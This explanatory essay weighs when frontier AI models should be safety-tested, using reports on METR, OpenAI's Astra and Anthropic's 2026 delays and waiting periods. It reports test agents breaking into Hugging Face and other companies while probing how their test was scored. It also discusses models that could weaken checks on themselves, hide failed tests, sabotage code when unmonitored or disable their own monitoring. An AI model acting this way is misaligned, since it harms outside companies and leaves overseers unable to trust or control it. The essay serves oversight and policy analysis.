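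METR had made a longer version of this argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which compares AI with other industries. Makers of cars, toys and medical devices test before sale because their products mainly endanger the buyer. A car with bad brakes endangers nobody while it is parked at the factory. But an AI model can harm the public before it has any customers. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might act on aims nobody gave it, during training or while staff are using it. Testing in the last weeks before release comes after these dangers have begun. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, and at the latest before many of their own staff use the model.

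### Theft and use inside the company

The argument is strongest for theft. A company can stop people from misusing a model by switching it off. But a thief can still take the weights for as long as the company keeps them, so METR considers training much harder to reverse than deployment.

A company can learn from an earlier test how well it needs to guard the weights, though the test doesn't prevent theft. Even a test on the last day of training may come too late, because a thief could already have copied an earlier checkpoint. METR therefore also asks developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to avoid building models that their protections can't handle. Forecasts can easily be wrong. OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra only after running tests on the model.

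Testing does even less to prevent misuse by employees. An employee with access to a version without safeguards gets what they ask for, whether or not a red team has examined it. Monitoring and whistleblower protection are more useful here, and METR recommends both. Its post gives no example of such misuse, so this danger is inferred rather than based on a known case.

The third danger depends on what work companies give to unreleased models. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on LessWrong, points out that companies use these models to write security-critical code and to analyse the results of safety tests. A model with bad aims could use either job to weaken the checks on itself. After reviewing public material, the author also worried that companies mostly didn't monitor this work. Monitoring has since increased, at least at OpenAI, which began monitoring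 every use of Astra as an agent in August 2026. But a monitor has to recognise subtle flaws in security code, which even a human reviewer might miss.

### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, according to the investigation METR published in August. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

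Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, about a week after Hugging Face had detected the break-in, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company watching its test closely should have known about the attack first.

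OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept the largest training run it had planned on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. A rule that applied only to launches would not have required either pause.

The breach supports Hobbhahn's claim that a model can harm outsiders during an internal test. It gives less support to the conclusion that developers should test earlier, because the harm happened during a test. If a company moves its hacking tests from the week before launch to the middle of training, it learns about dangerous abilities sooner, but it also has the model look for security flaws when the company knows less about what the model can do.

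KTVU lists similar disclosures by three developers besides OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta blamed a misconfigured test for an attack by its Muse model on another company. Google disclosed in September, only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, that Gemini had hacked into three companies the previous May. A released model could do the same in a poorly isolated test, so these incidents are better evidence about containment than about when to test.

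Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help. But he said none of them solves the basic problem of building a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. A developer that accepts Hobbhahn's argument therefore has to improve its containment before it starts testing its models earlier.

### How long models stay inside a company

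METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic suggests that a company can finish training a model months before releasing it, so a test before release may not be an early test. The report describes three models that Anthropic had not released by 5 November, when METR published it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. The first had therefore been finished for roughly 14 to 18 weeks when the report came out.

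Internal use may begin before training ends, if staff try an earlier checkpoint, or some time afterwards, if the company holds the finished model back for tests. But by the autumn employees were certainly using the most capable of these models. They roughly estimated that it gave them a 12-fold speed-up, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR found that people still controlled the research and used the models mainly as assistants, though it saw signs that models working on their own would soon contribute more.

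Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and the public still didn't have it four months later, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. Some outside partners had access during that time. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

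Both examples come from one company in one year, so they show how late a traditional test can be, but not how long other developers use their models internally before release. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented period among recent models, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If staff use a model for 14 weeks before release and outside testers get it for only the last four, staff will have used it for ten weeks before anyone outside the company examines it.

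A late finding may also force the company to recheck that work. Suppose the model writes 1,000 code changes a day, and in week 11 a tester discovers that it sometimes hides failed tests. The company now has 70,000 changes that it can't fully trust, some of which may be in the program that checks the next model. If the tester had found the fault before internal use began, the company would have had nothing to recheck.

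### What release still changes

Release greatly increases the number of people who can misuse a model. If one person in 100,000 would use it to plan an attack, a company with 3,000 employees has about a 3% chance of employing such a person, while 100 million users would include about 1,000. A malicious employee may be more dangerous than a malicious user because employees may have a version without safeguards, but screening and monitoring 3,000 people is far easier than screening everyone who opens an account.

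Anthropic postponed some launches in 2026 because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model through its API, and that developers should continue it. But it objects to treating an unreleased model as safe.

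An earlier test also can't replace a final one for a model with open weights, because the company can't withdraw the version it publishes.

Outsiders such as regulators, journalists and competitors can also check what day a model went on sale and whether the company had published the report that California requires by then. The start of internal use is much harder to pin down. One engineer may try the model on Monday, 30 colleagues may join her by Friday, and an automated system may begin sending it work over the weekend. If a law set the limit at 20 users, a company could stay under it by giving the model to 19 people and letting each of them run a thousand agents. It would probably be better to define internal use by what the model can do, such as changing the company's code without a person's approval.

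Rules that delay only the release may make some dangers worse. AI Futures Notes argues that a model used to design its successor can influence the successor's aims. If nobody checks the first model until the company wants to sell the second, it may already have passed on any fault in its own aims. Delaying release also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Outside researchers can't study the model, and defenders can't use it to find flaws in their own systems.

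The post therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. A footnote suggests that companies should release a model that can automate AI research, or nearly can, before using it for their own research, which would reverse the usual order. The post concedes that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public model also helps competitors advance. It might also be politically easier to win a delay in release first and a delay in internal use later. The author is "far from confident" about the overall balance.

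The right response depends on what the testers have found. If the public could easily get weapon instructions from a model, the company should hold back the release, but its safety researchers can probably keep working with the model. If the model sabotages code when it detects no monitoring, delaying the release protects customers but leaves the model inside the company, where it could do the most damage.

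### Testing more than one checkpoint

A developer that tests earlier still has to test again, because later training can add hacking skills, weaken refusals or make the model better at recognising a test. Later training can also remove a fault that alarmed the first testers.

One large advantage of early testing is that the company can still undo training. In a proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, developers look for signs of misalignment during fine-tuning. If they find any, they try to identify the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and train again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans. They roll the model out to internal researchers and outside users only once it appears well aligned, and they continue to monitor it.

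But repeated attempts also give a bad model more chances to pass. Suppose every attempt produces a badly aligned model, and the test misses one such model in ten. After seven attempts, there is about a 52% chance that at least one has passed. The developers might believe they had fixed the problem when they had only found a version the test missed. They can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for the model they intend to deploy.

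The cost of testing several checkpoints depends mostly on how thorough each test is. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the AEF-1 standard for evaluations and the EU's code of practice both treat 20 working days as a reasonable minimum, which AEF-1 applies to substantially new systems. In an illustrative case, a developer wants results at four points: after the first stage of training, midway through reinforcement learning, before internal use and before release. A full test takes five people 20 days and includes 3,000 automated runs at $429 each, the median price of GPT-6 Astra's runs against AISI's imitation company network. A short check takes two people two days and includes 100 runs.

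| Plan | Staff time | Computing | Delay if other work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test before release only | 100 person-days | $1.3 million | 4 weeks |
| Full test at all four points | 400 person-days | $5.1 million | 16 weeks |
| Short checks at the first two points, full tests at the last two | 208 person-days | $2.7 million | About 9 weeks |

A company that spends billions on data centres could easily afford any of these computing bills, though a non-profit evaluator that had to pay for its own computing might struggle. The delay is a more serious problem. A developer can avoid most of it by continuing to train the model during the tests, but then a finding that arrives after four weeks applies to a month-old checkpoint. That may be acceptable early in training, when the purpose is to notice a trend, but it is a poor basis for giving thousands of employees access to the model.

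The third plan seems the most sensible because it puts the full tests before the two largest increases in access. If the model changes little between internal use and release, the last test could be shorter and focus on the safeguards that customers will encounter.

METR found that AI companies' safety policies commonly include conditions for halting development as well as deployment. But an early test has little effect if nobody has decided which result would stop training.

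### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed delays at three stages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that developers needed to slow down enough to handle a dangerous period safely, but that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed five principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

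The first delay was to pre-training, the initial stage of training. Anthropic postponed it for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

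Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the training delay. He said the delay gave the company time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

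These decisions show that a developer can require one check before training and another before internal use, as Hobbhahn and METR want. Worries about theft and alignment delayed the training, while weak protection against misuse delayed some of the launches.

The pause in releases was narrower than it may sound. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had continued to update Mythos and Fable in the preceding months. Tech Trenches dates the latest updates to 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei called the delays costly, but customers still had new products to buy.

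Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't check the training delay. They never saw the original November date and won't see training begin in January, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The share prospectus Anthropic filed in October had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The blog accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences. METR's employees inside Anthropic could make the next delay easier to verify, if they can see the training schedule and report whether the company kept to it.

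### Waiting periods

A waiting period sets a minimum time between two steps in a model's development. In November 2026, Anna Wang proposed that a developer register each checkpoint with an auditor and then wait a fixed number of days before using it internally. Anthropic announced a narrower waiting period at the end of that month. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research intended to make future models more capable.

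| | Wang's proposal | Anthropic's experiment | The law Amodei favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to wait | Internal use | Research to improve future models' capabilities | Use of a much more capable model to improve future frontier models |
| How long | A fixed number of days after registration | 14 days after training | About 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Who would know | The auditor, from registration | Anthropic, and any evaluators it informs | A government agency, if the law required reporting |

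Amodei presents the wait as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. In the extreme case, each model would build its successor without people intervening or understanding what it had done. The wait makes it harder for this cycle to run faster than people can follow.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, estimates how much time such rules would gain. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two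 weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

By the same method, the six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All the figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, so comparing them is probably more useful than relying on any single one. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, along with limits on the computing power that companies can use for AI research.

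Fourteen days is also a short time for testing. It contains ten working days, half the number the EU's code gives as an example for most evaluations, and METR's active work on GPT-5 took three weeks. The wait is still much longer than the three days Apollo had with Astra. A period of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a full test, a repair and a second test.

Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work is harder to judge. Mynavi News reports that the company can use the new model for this work during the 14 days, once it has cleared the model for internal use. The exemption allows researchers to study the model by running it, and a model that is excellent at finding software flaws can help protect the weights. But a misaligned model could also do the most harm when working on security code or analyzing safety tests. The most important test is therefore the one Anthropic runs before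 it clears a model for internal use, and the 14-day rule doesn't set a minimum time for that test.

The two kinds of research can also be hard to tell apart. A programme that helps engineers find mistakes in training code might make the next model both safer and more capable. Anthropic's rule lets the company decide which kind of work this is, as Tech Trenches complains. Wang's proposal avoids the problem by delaying all internal use, but that would also delay the defensive work.

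A waiting period gives testers time, but it doesn't guarantee them access to the model or require the company to act on what they find. Suppose a rule requires only that a company wait 14 days before using a new checkpoint. An auditor who learns of the checkpoint on the first day but receives access on the tenth has four days left to test it. Even with access from the start, she might discover on day 13 that the model disables its own monitoring, and the company could still start using the model the next day.

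In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a similar point about slowing down in general, writing that "we must make wise use of the time we gain." His November proposals go beyond giving testers more time. They include mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, risk assessments before training and internal use, and a government power to block either if the danger to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but warns that disputes over when to use it will be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

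Anthropic's delay to its next training run has no fixed end, and the company says it will wait longer if security and alignment haven't improved enough by January. A fixed period would be easier for outsiders to check, but it would end on schedule even if the tests had gone badly. A rule could combine the two approaches by requiring a delay of at least 60 days and then a published statement from the evaluators on which tests they finished, what they found and whether the company fixed any problems.
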